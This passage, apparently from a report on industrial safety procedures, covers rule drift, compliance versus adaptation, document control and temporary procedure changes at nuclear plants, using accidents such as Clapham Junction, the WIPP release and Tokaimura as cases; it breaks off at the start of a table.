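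The engineers Vaughan studied mostly followed NASA's rules for reviewing such problems. In her account of "normalisation of deviance", the participants did not think they were deviating, though people often use the term for any bad habit. An outsider comparing the damaged rings with the original design would have seen a large difference, but the engineers saw only a small change from the previous flight. The gradual switch from a bolt to cord before the second N-Prime accident happened in a similar way. The idea is easiest to apply in hindsight. Engineers accept many small anomalies that never lead to an accident, and the theory gives no clear way to tell beforehand which are dangerous.

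Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, proposed "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994 in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. In his account, rules are written for situations where several units depend closely on each other. On most days they do not, so the full set of rules seems excessive, and each unit gradually settles on a way of working that suits its own tasks. This causes no trouble until a day when the units do depend on each other and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. In Iraq, the helicopter crews were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong identification code for the area, both of which had become routine.

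The invented pump procedure OP-114 shows how this could happen in a plant. Over several months, the operators cut the ten-minute wait to two minutes because valve V-22 has never leaked. Meanwhile, the mechanics stop taking care to loosen the pump casing slowly because the operators' isolation has always held. Each change looks safe because of a precaution that the other group has dropped. The main difference from Vaughan's case is that nobody reviews either change, whereas her engineers repeatedly examined the evidence and accepted it.

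Unwritten customs can also protect against errors. *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) describes a case at Eastern Airlines in 1983. Mechanics there routinely replaced a small metal detector in each engine, and had always collected the new detectors from the foreman's office with sealing rings already fitted. One night the office had none, so a mechanic took three from the stock room. They were tagged as serviceable but had no rings, and he and a colleague fitted them without checking. All three engines leaked oil in flight, but the crew managed to restart one and landed safely.

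The airline had already had 12 similar incidents in 20 months. Each time, management had blamed the mechanics without changing the procedure. US accident investigators found that disciplining and retraining individuals had left poor procedures and undocumented norms in place. Requiring mechanics to follow the written procedure would have helped only if managers had also compared that procedure with how people actually got their parts.

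### Strict compliance or skilled adaptation

These findings bear on a long-running disagreement about what a procedure is for. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a two-part review by Andrew Hale and David Borys, compares two models of safety rules. In model 1, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance and workers follow it, so a departure is a violation that managers should prevent. In model 2, a rule is a general guide that cannot cover every situation, and a competent worker adapts it to the job. Gaps between the rule and the work are therefore normal, and managers should try to learn from them.

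The argument for model 1 is that a worker may have no way of knowing why a step matters. The step may guard against a rare failure that the worker has never seen, or another team may rely on its result. Air Midwest Flight 5481, which Hobbs also describes, crashed after take-off in January 2003, killing all 21 people on board. A day earlier, a mechanic had tightened the cables that move the elevators, the surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down. The manual had no separate procedure for cable tension and required the whole rigging procedure. The mechanic and the inspector training him thought that only the steps about tension applied, so they selected only those. The mechanic accidentally halved the elevators' downward travel, and they left out a cross-check of elevator position that might have revealed the mistake. The aircraft was also overloaded and too heavy at the back, so the restricted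 elevator was one of two causes.

Both men meant to do the job properly and made a selection that looked sensible, so the case is a problem for anyone who trusts competent people to adapt. It is also a problem for model 1, because the manufacturer had provided no procedure for a common adjustment. The main objection to strict compliance is that written procedures are never complete. "Working to rule" is a form of industrial action because an organisation slows down when staff do only what the rules require. If managers demand full compliance while depending on people to depart from it, workers may stop taking any of the rules seriously.

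Airlines require a crew to abandon an approach if the aircraft is not at the right speed, power and configuration by a set height. Dismukes and Berman saw crews continue unstable approaches past that height on eight flights. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one became stable only at 200 feet. Some pilots will continue too far if the rule allows judgement. But if it allows none, and the airline also presses pilots to arrive on time without telling them how to choose between the two, they may treat the rule as a formality. Dismukes and Berman advise airlines to state which limits are absolute and to discuss openly how much judgement pilots may use elsewhere.

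Model 2 better fits how skilled people describe their own work. The technicians McDonald and colleagues interviewed felt responsible for the safety of the aircraft as a whole, and some said that they signed for its airworthiness, not for having followed each step. This attitude gives an organisation people who can handle situations no one planned for. Edwards (2005), in *Non Compliance in Aircraft Maintenance*, accepts that the professionalism of individual engineers generally produces safe work, but adds that their personal standards are unsystematic and that companies should not rely on them.

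That is a serious objection to model 2, because nobody else can review an adaptation that only one person knows about. Good results do not show whether the adaptation was sound, since most departures have no visible effect. McDonald and colleagues warn that once actual practice routinely differs from official practice, the actual practice escapes scrutiny and the organisation loses any objective standard of safety.

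Hale and Borys put monitoring and revising rules at the centre of rule management, without choosing one model. They want the people who follow a rule to help keep it up to date, in regular discussion with supervisors and technical experts. They offer this as a framework for others to test in the field.

### Bourrier's comparison of nuclear plants

In the 1990s, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier compared maintenance at four nuclear plants, two in France and two in the United States, to learn what people did when a procedure did not fit the job. She studied the plants during outages, the planned shutdowns in which a plant refuels and crews carry out thousands of jobs against a deadline.

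At the American plant with the strictest compliance, workers stopped and asked for a change. They could do this because the plant kept engineers and procedure writers close to the work, where they could approve a correction quickly. At the French plants, the procedure writers were more distant from the crews, and formal changes came slowly. Workers there tended to make the adjustment themselves and carry on, often without telling the writers. Both groups adapted, but they differed in whether their changes were reviewed and passed on to the next crew.

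On this reading, compliance depended less on workers' attitudes than on how fast they could get a procedure changed. A plant that wants people to stop at a wrong step has to make stopping quick and easy. The comparison also suggests that the two models can work together, with workers adapting procedures and reviewers controlling the changes.

McDonald and colleagues' results fit this less well. Their four firms had very different safety management systems but similar rates of departure. Even the firm with the most thorough auditing had a rate of 37%. The researchers attributed this to a professional culture that aircraft technicians share wherever they work. Another possible explanation is that none of the firms could change procedures quickly enough to affect the rate, since aircraft manufacturers write much of the maintenance manual. With only 286 answers from four firms, the survey could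 also have missed a moderate difference between them.

Bourrier's evidence is suggestive at best. Four plants are too few to separate the effect of how quickly procedures were changed from the effects of other differences, including regulators, labour relations and the use of contractors. She observed and interviewed people but did not produce a rate of departure that others could compare. The cause may also run the other way, because a plant that punishes every departure will soon need a fast way to change its procedures, or work will stop. Her fieldwork predates the electronic document systems that plants use now, which may have shortened the wait for changes. A stronger test would count departures at one plant before and after it speeds up procedure changes, without changing discipline or staffing.

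## Writing and issuing a procedure so that the right version is used

Workers have less reason to change a procedure during a job if it is right when they receive it. Confusing documentation had misled nearly all the engineers in the Australian survey, and a careful writer can prevent some of that confusion.

A manager must first decide whether the task needs a procedure. The IAEA suggests asking, among other things, whether training alone is enough, how closely the work is supervised, and what would happen if a worker did it wrongly. The manager then has to choose a writer. Operators and engineers who write part-time know the equipment but may have to relearn the format each time. A dedicated group writes more consistently but can lose touch with the plant, so some plants rotate technical staff through it for a year or two, although the newcomers are slower at first.

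### Wording the steps

According to the IAEA, procedure writers commonly write for the least experienced person qualified to do the task alone. Engineers often write for other engineers, but many users of the procedures left education after secondary school. Some plants therefore use a word processor to check a draft's reading level, adjusting for technical terms the users already know.

Each step should contain one action, because a single set of initials cannot show which of two actions someone completed. In step 4 of the invented pump procedure OP-114, the operator closes valve V-22, then V-21, and locks both, but has only one box to initial. If the operator has to leave after closing V-22, the box stays blank and the next operator cannot tell from the page which valves are shut. However, limiting every step to one action would lengthen OP-114 from eight steps to about twenty, and people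 can lose sight of the overall task in a long list of small steps. A reasonable compromise is to split a step wherever leaving it half done would be dangerous or hard to notice.

An acceptance limit needs a number, a unit and the conditions for taking the reading, such as the ten-minute wait in step 5. A second check needs to be assigned to a job title that one person on the shift will recognise as their own. The writer should also state what kind of check counts. Callaway Energy Center's *Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook*, a pocket guide for staff at a nuclear plant in Missouri, allows independent verification either by looking at the valve itself or by observing an effect of its position, such as flow downstream. If the verifier must look at the valve itself, the step has to say so.

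Writers can avoid vague verbs by working from a list of approved ones, each with a fixed meaning, which the IAEA includes among the usual contents of a plant's guide for procedure writers. "Assure the configuration of the cart", the kind of wording that left the N-Prime crew without a defined check, could become:

| Step | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technician: at the cart, touch and count the bolts that hold the adapter plate to it. The count must be 24. | Count and initials |
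| 2 | Quality inspector: repeat the count at the cart without looking at the technician's figure. The count must be 24. | Count and initials |
| 3 | If either count is not 24, stop and call the test engineer. | Time of call, or N/A |

A person can still write 24 without counting, but can no longer claim to have misunderstood what the step required.

Explanations make a procedure harder to use, so the IAEA suggests keeping the reasons for each task in a separate supporting document. For OP-114, this document would record how quickly pressure builds behind a leaking valve and why ten minutes is long enough to reveal the leak. Anyone who later wants to shorten the wait can then see what it protects against. Such a record might also have helped the people who reviewed changes to N-Prime's antenna procedure before the satellite's second accident, in 2007. Over time, those changes had replaced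 the antenna's hold-down bolt with cord.

### Trying it out at the equipment

A desk check can establish whether a procedure agrees with the drawings and the plant's rules. Validation tests whether people can use it and whether it works as intended. The IAEA lists five methods, from the most rigorous to the least: performing the real job, simulating it, walking through it, discussing it around a table, and comparing the procedure with a similar one. Many plants match the effort to the consequences of a mistake. A discussion is enough for a record-keeping procedure, but an emergency procedure may need a mock-up or a full control-room simulator. A simulator can give misleading results if its model of the plant is inaccurate.

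For OP-114, a walk-through would take about an hour and might reveal problems that no drawing shows. For example, gauge PG-5 may be marked only every half bar, so nobody can read 0.2 bar on it, or the second operator may need a key to reach the breaker. The writer should bring people who will do the job, including someone fairly new to it, because the writer already knows what each step is supposed to mean and will fill in gaps without noticing.

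Some plants treat a procedure's first real use as the last stage of validation. This costs little and is realistic, but the crew has to deal with any mistakes in the text while working on live equipment. The IAEA advises that users should know whether a procedure has been validated, so that they can take extra care if it has not. If validation was poor, crews usually have trouble at the same step each time. They may repeatedly phone the supervisor, write notes in the margin, or leave the same reading blank.

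### Choosing the reviewers: the Los Alamos waste drum

Too many reviewers can be as unhelpful as too few, since each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. The IAEA recommends making the process as simple and fast as possible, with no unnecessary reviews, and ensuring that each reviewer knows which aspects to examine. Whoever routes the draft has to work out which disciplines the change affects. For example, someone who understands valve leakage should review a longer wait in OP-114, and a chemist should review a new sealing compound in the pump.

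A procedure reviewed by the wrong people can cause harm even if every worker follows it. On 14 February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory breached underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from the US nuclear weapons programme. According to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and traces of plutonium and americium were found outside the site. The department's investigation board concluded that the release above ground was preventable.

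Workers at Los Alamos mixed an absorbent into waste containing nitrate salts to soak up liquid before they sealed the drum. An issued revision of their procedure called for an organic absorbent, and they used a cat litter made from wheat. Wheat can burn, unlike mineral litter, and nitrate salts supply oxygen to a fire. The drum therefore held both a fuel and a source of oxygen, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed.

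The error was in the approved text, so checking the revision number would not have helped these workers. Clearer wording would not have helped either, because "Add an organic absorbent" is already a single, clear action. "Organic" is only two letters away from the safe choice, "inorganic", and a proofreader would have had no reason to object to it, though someone who knew how nitrates react probably would have.

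The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) alerted the Energy Secretary that the treatment of the drums might be linked to the repository's closure. According to *Los Alamos Addressing DOE IG's Waste Processing Recommendations*, a report in the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, the Inspector General found that the laboratory had not fully considered how the nitrate salts might react with organic absorbents and with the liquids used to neutralise acid. The laboratory had also not followed its own procedures for revising its processes.

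The accident shows that workers cannot tell from a revision number who has reviewed the text. It isn't evidence that a full review would have missed the problem, because Los Alamos issued the revision without completing the review its rules required.

One safeguard is a change form with specific questions, such as whether the change introduces a new material or alters a limit, a waiting time or the order of steps. A "yes" to the question about materials would send the draft to a chemist. This depends on the person filling in the form recognising that a material is new. They might treat a different brand of cat litter as a purchasing matter and answer "no".

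### Approval, issue and withdrawal

The approver gives the procedure a revision number and an effective date, which can be later than the approval to leave time for training. For example, if the plant approves Revision 5 of OP-114 on Monday and trains the last shift on Thursday, it can make Revision 5 effective on Friday and keep Revision 4 in force until then. If Revision 4 is dangerous, however, the plant should withdraw it at once and stop the job until people are ready to use its replacement. The IAEA also recommends having a way to determine which revision was in effect at any given time, because investigators need to know this after an accident.

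The distribution list should cover every place where people use the procedure, not just the managers responsible for it. For each controlled copy, someone delivers the new revision and takes the old one away. Some plants mark every page of a controlled copy with a coloured stamp, initialled by an authorised person, so that a black-and-white photocopy is easy to recognise. The IAEA described this practice in 1998, but cheap colour copiers have since made the stamp less reliable. Plants with several reactors may print each unit's procedures on a different colour of paper, because a modification can reach one unit months before another.

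Old instructions also remain in use outside the procedure. A label beside PG-5 that reads "max 0.5 bar" would keep the Revision 3 limit in use long after the last copy of that revision was removed. The IAEA therefore wants plants to control labels and other operator aids together with the procedures. Forms, certificates and training notes that cite the old revision need the same control.

### Clapham Junction: instructions that never took effect

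On 12 December 1988, a commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London and then struck a third. The collision killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. A signal had failed to turn red behind the stationary train. The public inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), traced the fault to work done two weeks earlier. A technician had left an old wire connected at one end and pushed the other end aside. The loose end touched its former terminal and fed current into the signal's circuit.

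An independent wire count would have found the mistake. In this test, someone other than the installer counts the wires at each terminal, and here the count would have found two where there should have been one. British Rail, the state-owned operator, had written instructions that covered both the loose wire and the count:

- **SI-16 (November 1983)** required staff to insulate and secure loose wire ends. The technician was supposed to have a copy but first saw one after the accident.
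- **SL-Provisional (October 1985)** required a wire count. Staff received it as a draft. After a series of dangerous signal failures that November, managers sent out a letter giving it full force, but the letter never reached the engineer who later tested the work at Clapham.
- **SL-53 (May 1987)** replaced it and also required the count. Supervisors were meant to receive SL-53 but did not, and nobody issued the checklists that went with it.

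The engineer who had led the region's testing team thought that SL-Provisional was only a consultation draft. At the time of the accident, he still believed that SL-53 was not in force.

British Rail's distribution system relied on staff to notice what they had not received. Each new instruction listed the number of the previous one for every grade of staff, and anyone with a gap in their file was supposed to ask for the missing document. An administrator once registered SL-Provisional as SL-53, although the printed copies did not have that number. The next instruction then listed SL-53 as its predecessor, before any document with that number existed. Managers should have received many enquiries but did not, and Hidden thought this should have alerted them to a failure of the system. An issuer can avoid depending on staff to notice a gap by requiring each recipient to acknowledge a document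 and following up missing replies.

Better delivery of these documents might not have prevented the accident. The engineer who tested the work had received SL-53 in his in-tray, with no explanation of how to apply it. His predecessor had glanced through it and filed it. Neither followed it, and Hidden concluded that three engineers would all have omitted the wire count if they had been in charge that day. The technician described the rules in SI-16 as common sense, so a copy might not have changed how he handled the wire.

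SL-53 was also difficult to follow as written. It gave long lists of duties to three people, and its opening section described the role of the person in overall charge of testing. The engineer at Clapham did not think this meant him, because he considered his grade too low. In August 1987, construction staff told a manager that the instruction was unworkable because it did not allow them to delegate. The manager asked his superior for clarification but never received a written reply. If the writers had walked through one weekend's testing with the people who did it, they would probably have heard these objections before issuing SL-53.

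Hidden held that managers who issue an instruction must make sure that it reaches staff and train them to use it. British Rail had also failed to update related paperwork when it withdrew documents. On test certificates still in use in 1988, engineers confirmed that they had tested equipment as prescribed in Rule 77, which British Rail had abolished in 1972.

In RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (2018), the chief inspector of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) said that the recommendations of the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham accident had fundamentally changed several aspects of how the railway is run. The Waterloo collision nevertheless had similarities to Clapham. According to the report, staff had added uncontrolled wiring without the safeguards in the testing standards, and it was still there when the line reopened. The investigators feared that the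 industry was forgetting the lessons of 1988.

### Using the procedure on the day

A worker should check the revision on the day of the job, even if the copy was current when someone printed it for the work package. The worker compares the revision number and effective date with the document register and looks for any temporary changes. If a job is postponed from Friday to Monday, the worker has to check again.

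The category of use determines how closely the operator works from the page. The IAEA assigns continuous use to work that is complex, safety-critical or done less than once a quarter. It also assigns it to jobs that affect plant reliability or compliance with the formal operating limits, jobs in which people in several places have to coordinate their actions, and jobs in which workers have to record each step as they perform it. Reference use is only for work in which a mistake has no immediate consequences.

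These features can conflict. Continuous use is the better choice for OP-114 because a missed step could expose mechanics to pressurised water and the procedure requires initials throughout. This holds even though a crew that isolates pump P-2 every month may know the procedure by heart, which would seem to favour reference use. A useful test is whether anyone would notice a skipped step before it could hurt someone.

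At Callaway Energy Center, technical instructions are for continuous use unless marked otherwise, so the strictest category applies if the writer forgets to choose one. Sections of a document can have different categories, but each section has only one. Under reference use, the worker may perform several steps before looking at the page again, but must still follow the written order. A supervisor may require continuous use for a reference procedure. If the worker's hands are full, a colleague can read the steps aloud, in person or over a direct link.

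If a plant requires continuous use, meaning step-by-step reading, for trivial tasks, its staff may start ignoring the requirement on dangerous ones as well. The Australian survey found that people who know a job well often leave the manual closed. A clean copy at the end of a long, dirty job suggests that nobody used it during the work.

Workers also need to keep their place. At Callaway Energy Center, the worker circles the step number, reads the step, does it, and then draws a slash through the circle. Workers mark cautions and notes the same way because they are easy to skip. After an interruption, a circle without a slash means that someone started the step and may not have finished it, whereas a single tick could mean either "started" or "done".

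When one worker hands an unfinished job to another, the first draws a line under the last completed step, writes "STOPPED" and adds a name, the date and the time. The second writes "CONTINUED" with the same details. Workers may skip this if the job continues without a break and they hand it over face to face on the spot. The plant also has workers repeat their self-check after an interruption. They can hang a marker on the equipment so that they return to the right valve and not an identical one beside it.

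The marks record only what people did, so an operator returning to OP-114 after a night away should confirm that the breaker and valves are still locked before continuing from step 6. The operator should also check the register again in case Revision 5 has come into force. If it has, the supervisor needs to decide which steps to repeat. Informal handovers are less dependable. At Clapham, the night shift was supposed to leave a note for the day shift about any problems. Hidden found that nobody had left a note on the weekend of the faulty wiring, although some of the trackside work was unfinished.

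### Paper and electronic copies

Electronic procedures make it easier to replace an old revision, but they also create copies that are harder to recognise.

| | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a revision | Someone visits every controlled copy | Connected screens show it at once; printouts and offline devices do not |
| An error in the master | Spreads as people print or collect new copies | Can reach every user at once |
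| Keeping one's place | A pen is enough | The software needs a marking function that survives a change of device |
| Loss of power or network | No effect on the copy in hand | The plant needs a backup, which can become outdated |
| Recognising an old copy | Stamp, coloured paper or visible wear | A saved file can look identical to the current one |

The IAEA accepts printing on demand as long as the control system ensures the user gets the approved version. It also recommends validating a procedure in the form people will use, because a page that works on paper may be awkward on a screen. Links make checking harder because users can take several routes through the same text. In 1998 there was no standard method for checking such procedures. The guidance was written for office networks and control-room computers, before tablets were common in the field.

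A tablet can keep a cached copy of a document so that it opens without a network. Suppose an operator downloads Revision 4 of OP-114 at 8:00 and goes down to a pump room with no signal. At 10:00 the plant issues Revision 5 with its thirty-minute wait. At 11:00 the tablet still displays Revision 4, which looks as official as it did at 8:00. A printout can go out of date in the same way, as can a file attached to an email or pasted into a work order.

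A plant can print the date and an expiry time on every page, and have the tablet show when it last contacted the server. It can also have the software lock a cached copy after a set number of hours. The lock should prevent a new job from starting, but it should not close the document while someone is partway through isolating a pump.

If the software automatically replaces Revision 4 with Revision 5 during a job, the step numbers may no longer match the operator's marks. It is safer to keep the starting revision open, alert the operator and supervisor to the new one, and have them agree how to proceed before anyone performs another step.

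## Changing a procedure while the work is under way

Workers will meet jobs that a procedure does not fit, however carefully the plant has validated it. For example, a gauge may be broken, a valve may have a new number, or scaffolding may block the way to a breaker. US nuclear plants handle these cases with temporary changes to the procedure, but it is hard to decide which changes are small enough for quick approval.

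### The steps of a temporary change

In the earlier example from OP-114, the invented pump procedure, gauge PG-5 was broken and the crew read a test gauge at vent valve V-24 instead. At a US nuclear plant, that change would go roughly like this:

1. The operator stops and leaves the equipment in a safe state. At step 5 the pump is off, its breaker is locked open and both valves are locked shut. The casing may still hold pressure, so the supervisor keeps the mechanics away from it.
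2. Someone writes out the proposed change, with the step numbers, the new wording and the reason. PG-5 appears twice in step 5, so both places need the new wording. The crew also has to remove the test gauge before anyone uses V-24 as a vent in step 8, which calls for an extra step with its own space for initials.
3. The preparer and the approvers decide whether the change alters the intent of the procedure. The pressure limit, the ten-minute wait and the second operator's check all stay, so it does not.
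4. They screen the change against the plant's safety analysis.
5. Two people approve it before anyone uses it. One is a member of plant management. The other is a senior reactor operator, whom the NRC has licensed to direct the people at the reactor's controls.
6. The supervisor marks every copy in use, including the second operator's.
7. The crew does the work from the marked copy.
8. The procedure's usual reviewers examine the change in full before a deadline, typically 14 days after the first approval.
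9. The plant cancels the change or makes it a revision. Here it would cancel the change once PG-5 is repaired.

Two forms from the 1980s in the NRC's public files show how plants documented mid-work changes to procedures. One is a *Procedure Modification Permit* from the San Onofre plant in California. The other is a *Temporary Change Approval Form* that staff at another plant filled in during December 1982.

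| | San Onofre permit | 1982 form |
|---|---|---|
| Question about intent | None on the form | Yes or no |
| Question about the safety analysis | If yes, the change is not authorised | If yes to this or to the question about intent, the review committee or superintendent must approve before issue |
| First signatures | Operations management and a senior reactor operator | Shift supervision and a member of management |
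| Final signatures | Manager of operations, within fourteen days | Review committee or section head, then the plant superintendent |
| Life of the change | No fixed date, but staff must re-evaluate it if relevant plant conditions change | 45 to 60 days |

Managers have fourteen days to complete their review, and workers may use the change for 45 to 60 days. A plant needs both limits because a reviewed change can stay in use after the broken gauge that made it necessary has been fixed. Fourteen days was also the usual review limit in the technical specifications of US plants at the time. These specifications commonly allowed a temporary change only if it kept the intent of the original procedure and two members of management had approved it, one of them a licensed senior operator.

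By the time a manager reviews the test gauge on day 14, the mechanics may have finished and the pump may be running again. The review therefore mostly protects the next user. The crew doing the work that night depends on the two people who sign first. If the manager rejects the change, someone also has to work out whether the job done under it is still sound.

The preparer of a San Onofre permit draws a line through every unused space so that nobody can add another change after it is signed. Signers enter the time as well as the date, so an investigator can check that approval came before the work. Staff attach the original to the affected procedure and send a copy to the supervisor responsible for operations procedures. Anyone working from an uncontrolled copy, which is printed on pink paper, must first compare it with a controlled copy and list any temporary changes that apply.

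Another way to mark a copy is to list each change on its cover. The cover of SNS's *Control of Temporary Hardware Changes/Bypasses*, a procedure for safety systems at a US research facility, has a table for "Hand Processed Changes" with columns for the change number, affected pages and initials. A worker who sees change 3 in the table but finds no mark on the page listed knows the copy is incomplete.

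### Screening against the plant's safety analysis

Each US reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, how staff operate it and the accidents it must withstand. The report can include assumptions about what operators do and how fast, so a change to a procedure may undermine the analysis even if the equipment stays the same.

The screening in step 4 comes from section 50.59 of Title 10, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. A company may change the procedures described in the report without asking the NRC first, but only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. The company must get a licence amendment beforehand if the change would do any of the following:

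- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
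- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses.

The first three lines each combine two criteria. Both 1980s forms use an older test, the "unreviewed safety question", which the NRC replaced in 1999. The preparer of the San Onofre permit had to say whether the change would increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, whereas the current rule allows a minimal increase.

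Few field changes need all eight questions. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), guidance for its inspectors, a company can first screen a change by asking whether it has an adverse effect on what the equipment is designed to do. If the reviewer cannot rule that out, the change needs a full evaluation. According to the guidance, a reviewer who only searches the report for the name of the equipment may miss indirect effects. Suppose the breaker for pump P-2 is jammed, and the crew proposes to open one further upstream. The intent of OP-114 would be unchanged, because the pump would still be safely cut off. But if the upstream breaker also feeds the fan that cools the standby pump's motor, the plant could lose both pumps, and a search for "P-2" might not reveal that risk.

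The company usually assesses the risk of temporary alterations that directly support maintenance under the NRC's maintenance rule instead, unless it expects them to remain for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. The test gauge at V-24 would probably fall into this group. It would still need its two signatures, because the process for changing procedures applies whichever assessment the company uses.

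A change can pass all eight criteria in Section 50.59 and still injure someone. In the NRC guidance, "consequences" means radiological consequences, so a mechanic scalded by water from a pump casing would not count. The criteria determine only whether a company needs the NRC's permission. The plant's own reviewers have to judge whether the change is a good idea, including for the people doing the job.

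If the company goes ahead after a full evaluation, it must keep that evaluation, including its reasons for not seeking an amendment, for five years. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore not receive a report of a change until long after the job, so much depends on the company assessing the change honestly at the time.

### Three changes to the pump procedure

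All three proposals below involve crossing out a few characters in OP-114, but only the first clearly leaves its intent unchanged and qualifies for field approval.

**A mismatched valve number.** The operator looks for drain valve V-23 and finds a valve tagged V-32. The tag or the procedure could be wrong, or this could be a different valve. The operator and supervisor trace the pipe and compare it with the current drawing, which shows that a maintenance crew replaced the valve last month and that V-32 is its new number. Correcting the procedure doesn't change the physical work the reviewers approved, so the two approvers can sign in the field. The old number appears twice in step 5 and once in step 8, and the mark-up has to correct all three. Since the new number is permanent, the change should become a revision.

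If the drawing still shows V-23, the tag is probably wrong and the procedure should stay as it is. Changing the procedure to match a bad tag would send the next operator to the wrong valve once someone corrects the tag.

In step 4, the operator closes discharge valve V-22 and then suction valve V-21. Scaffolding makes V-22 awkward to reach, so the crew wants to close V-21 first. The original order protects the suction pipework from pressure leaking back through V-22. Because the swap affects a safety measure, it needs a full review before anyone uses it, even though both valves would still end up shut and locked.

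Another swap might be acceptable. By step 8 the pressure test is complete, and the operator opens drain valve V-23 and vent valve V-24 and leaves both open. The approvers could allow the reverse order if nobody can name a hazard that depends on which valve opens first. But if nobody on shift knows the reason for the original order, they should assume there is one and ask someone who can find out.

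After the ten-minute wait, the gauge reads 0.3 bar, above the limit of 0.2, and the crew proposes raising the limit to 0.4 for this job. This cannot be a field change, because an acceptance limit is part of the procedure's intent. The reading may also mean that a valve is leaking. The crew can leave the pump isolated, look for the leak, or ask engineers whether another valve can be closed. If 0.2 bar is stricter than it needs to be, an engineer can show this and the plant can issue a new revision, but a crew waiting to open the pump is badly placed to judge.

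The third proposal might well pass the section 50.59 screening, because a little more pressure in an isolated pump has no obvious effect on a reactor accident. This is why the 1982 form has separate questions about intent and about the safety analysis.

### How harmless changes add up

As the second N-Prime accident showed, a procedure can lose a protection through a series of small changes. The ten-minute wait in OP-114 could disappear in three moves:

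1. To save time, the second operator starts the checks in step 6 while the first waits for the pressure to settle. Both tasks still happen in full.
2. The walk to the breaker and back takes twelve minutes. The first operator no longer needs a watch, so the words "wait ten minutes" become "wait until the second operator returns". The wait is now slightly longer than before.
3. Electricians move the breaker to a cabinet beside the pump. Someone updates its location in step 3, a correction much like the new valve number. The second operator now returns after two minutes.

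The third change does not alter the pressure test, so an approver would have no obvious reason to read step 5. The second change caused the problem by making a safety margin depend on the length of a walk, but it had no effect until the walk became shorter.

One defence is for the reviewer to compare each change with the last fully reviewed revision as well as with the current mark-up. The reviewer should also check the supporting document for the reasons behind each step.

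The NRC applies a similar idea to the safety analysis. A company judging a new change must account for every change made since it last sent the NRC an updated report. It must also judge unrelated changes separately, so that it cannot use an improvement in one place to avoid review of a weakness in another. A plant can go further and limit how many temporary changes a procedure may carry before someone has to review the whole document. The limit would be arbitrary, but without one it is hard to protect a crew working from a page with five mark-ups.

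### The emergency exception

Keeping to the licence would sometimes endanger people, so paragraph (x) of 10 CFR 50.54 allows a company to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent". Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of reactor rules, contains the same exception.

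These conditions exclude nearly every case in this section. A broken gauge is not an emergency, because the crew can leave the pump isolated and wait. Saving money, protecting a machine or finishing an outage on time would not qualify either. The words "immediately apparent" give some protection to an operator who acts quickly, because an investigator may later think of a permitted alternative that nobody could have been expected to see at the time.

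Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve such a departure. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed notice to reactor owners, added that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of someone who has one. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, and the NRC said that companies could keep this requirement but did not have to.

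The NRC's interpretation keeps the chain of command clear when time is short. But it also lets someone overrule a person who knows the controls better, so the industry's version seems safer when there is time for a short conversation. A company cannot set the minimum requirement itself. In 1993 one utility had to ask the regulator for a formal exemption from the senior-operator requirement, according to the NRC's *Forwards exemption from requirements of 10CFR50.54*.

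In less urgent cases, a company can ask the NRC to temporarily stop enforcing a requirement. The NRC may agree if, for example, strict compliance would force an unnecessary disturbance to the reactor with no benefit to health or safety. NRC staff decide on these requests, whereas in an emergency the company acts first on its own authority.

Seniority alone does not entitle someone to depart from a procedure. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #101*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a restart at the Columbia plant in Washington State in April 1995. The water in the reactor vessel was expanding as it warmed, and its level was nearing the top of the permitted band. The shift supervisor told the operator to "watch this" and slightly opened a valve to drain some of the water. The procedures did not allow this at that power level, because the pipework beyond the valve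 was not built for the pressure.

Two operators objected. The supervisor replied that the valve was not open, since its "open" light was off, but the light could stay off with the valve up to 4% open. The next crew closed the valve fully. The plant's owner later dismissed the supervisor and the shift manager. Nothing in Lochbaum's account suggests that the public needed immediate protection. The supervisor had also skipped the part of the process in which a second person could have refused.

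### Tokaimura: three changes to a uranium process

On 30 September 1999, workers at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction in a mixing tank. It continued for about 20 hours, and two of the workers later died. JCO had been moving away from the licensed process for six years.

The workers were dissolving uranium powder in nitric acid to make fuel for an experimental reactor. A chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, or critical, when enough uranium is close together. A tall, narrow vessel prevents this because many of the neutrons that would keep the reaction going escape through its sides. Fewer escape from a wide tank, so safety there depends on limiting the amount of uranium. The licence set that limit at 2.4 kg for uranium of this enrichment.

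*The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in Clefs CEA, the journal of France's atomic energy agency, gives the clearest account of the changes. The table follows it except for the oral approval, which comes from Kobayashi and Tamura's *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures.

| Year | Change | What still prevented criticality | Approval |
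|---|---|---|---|
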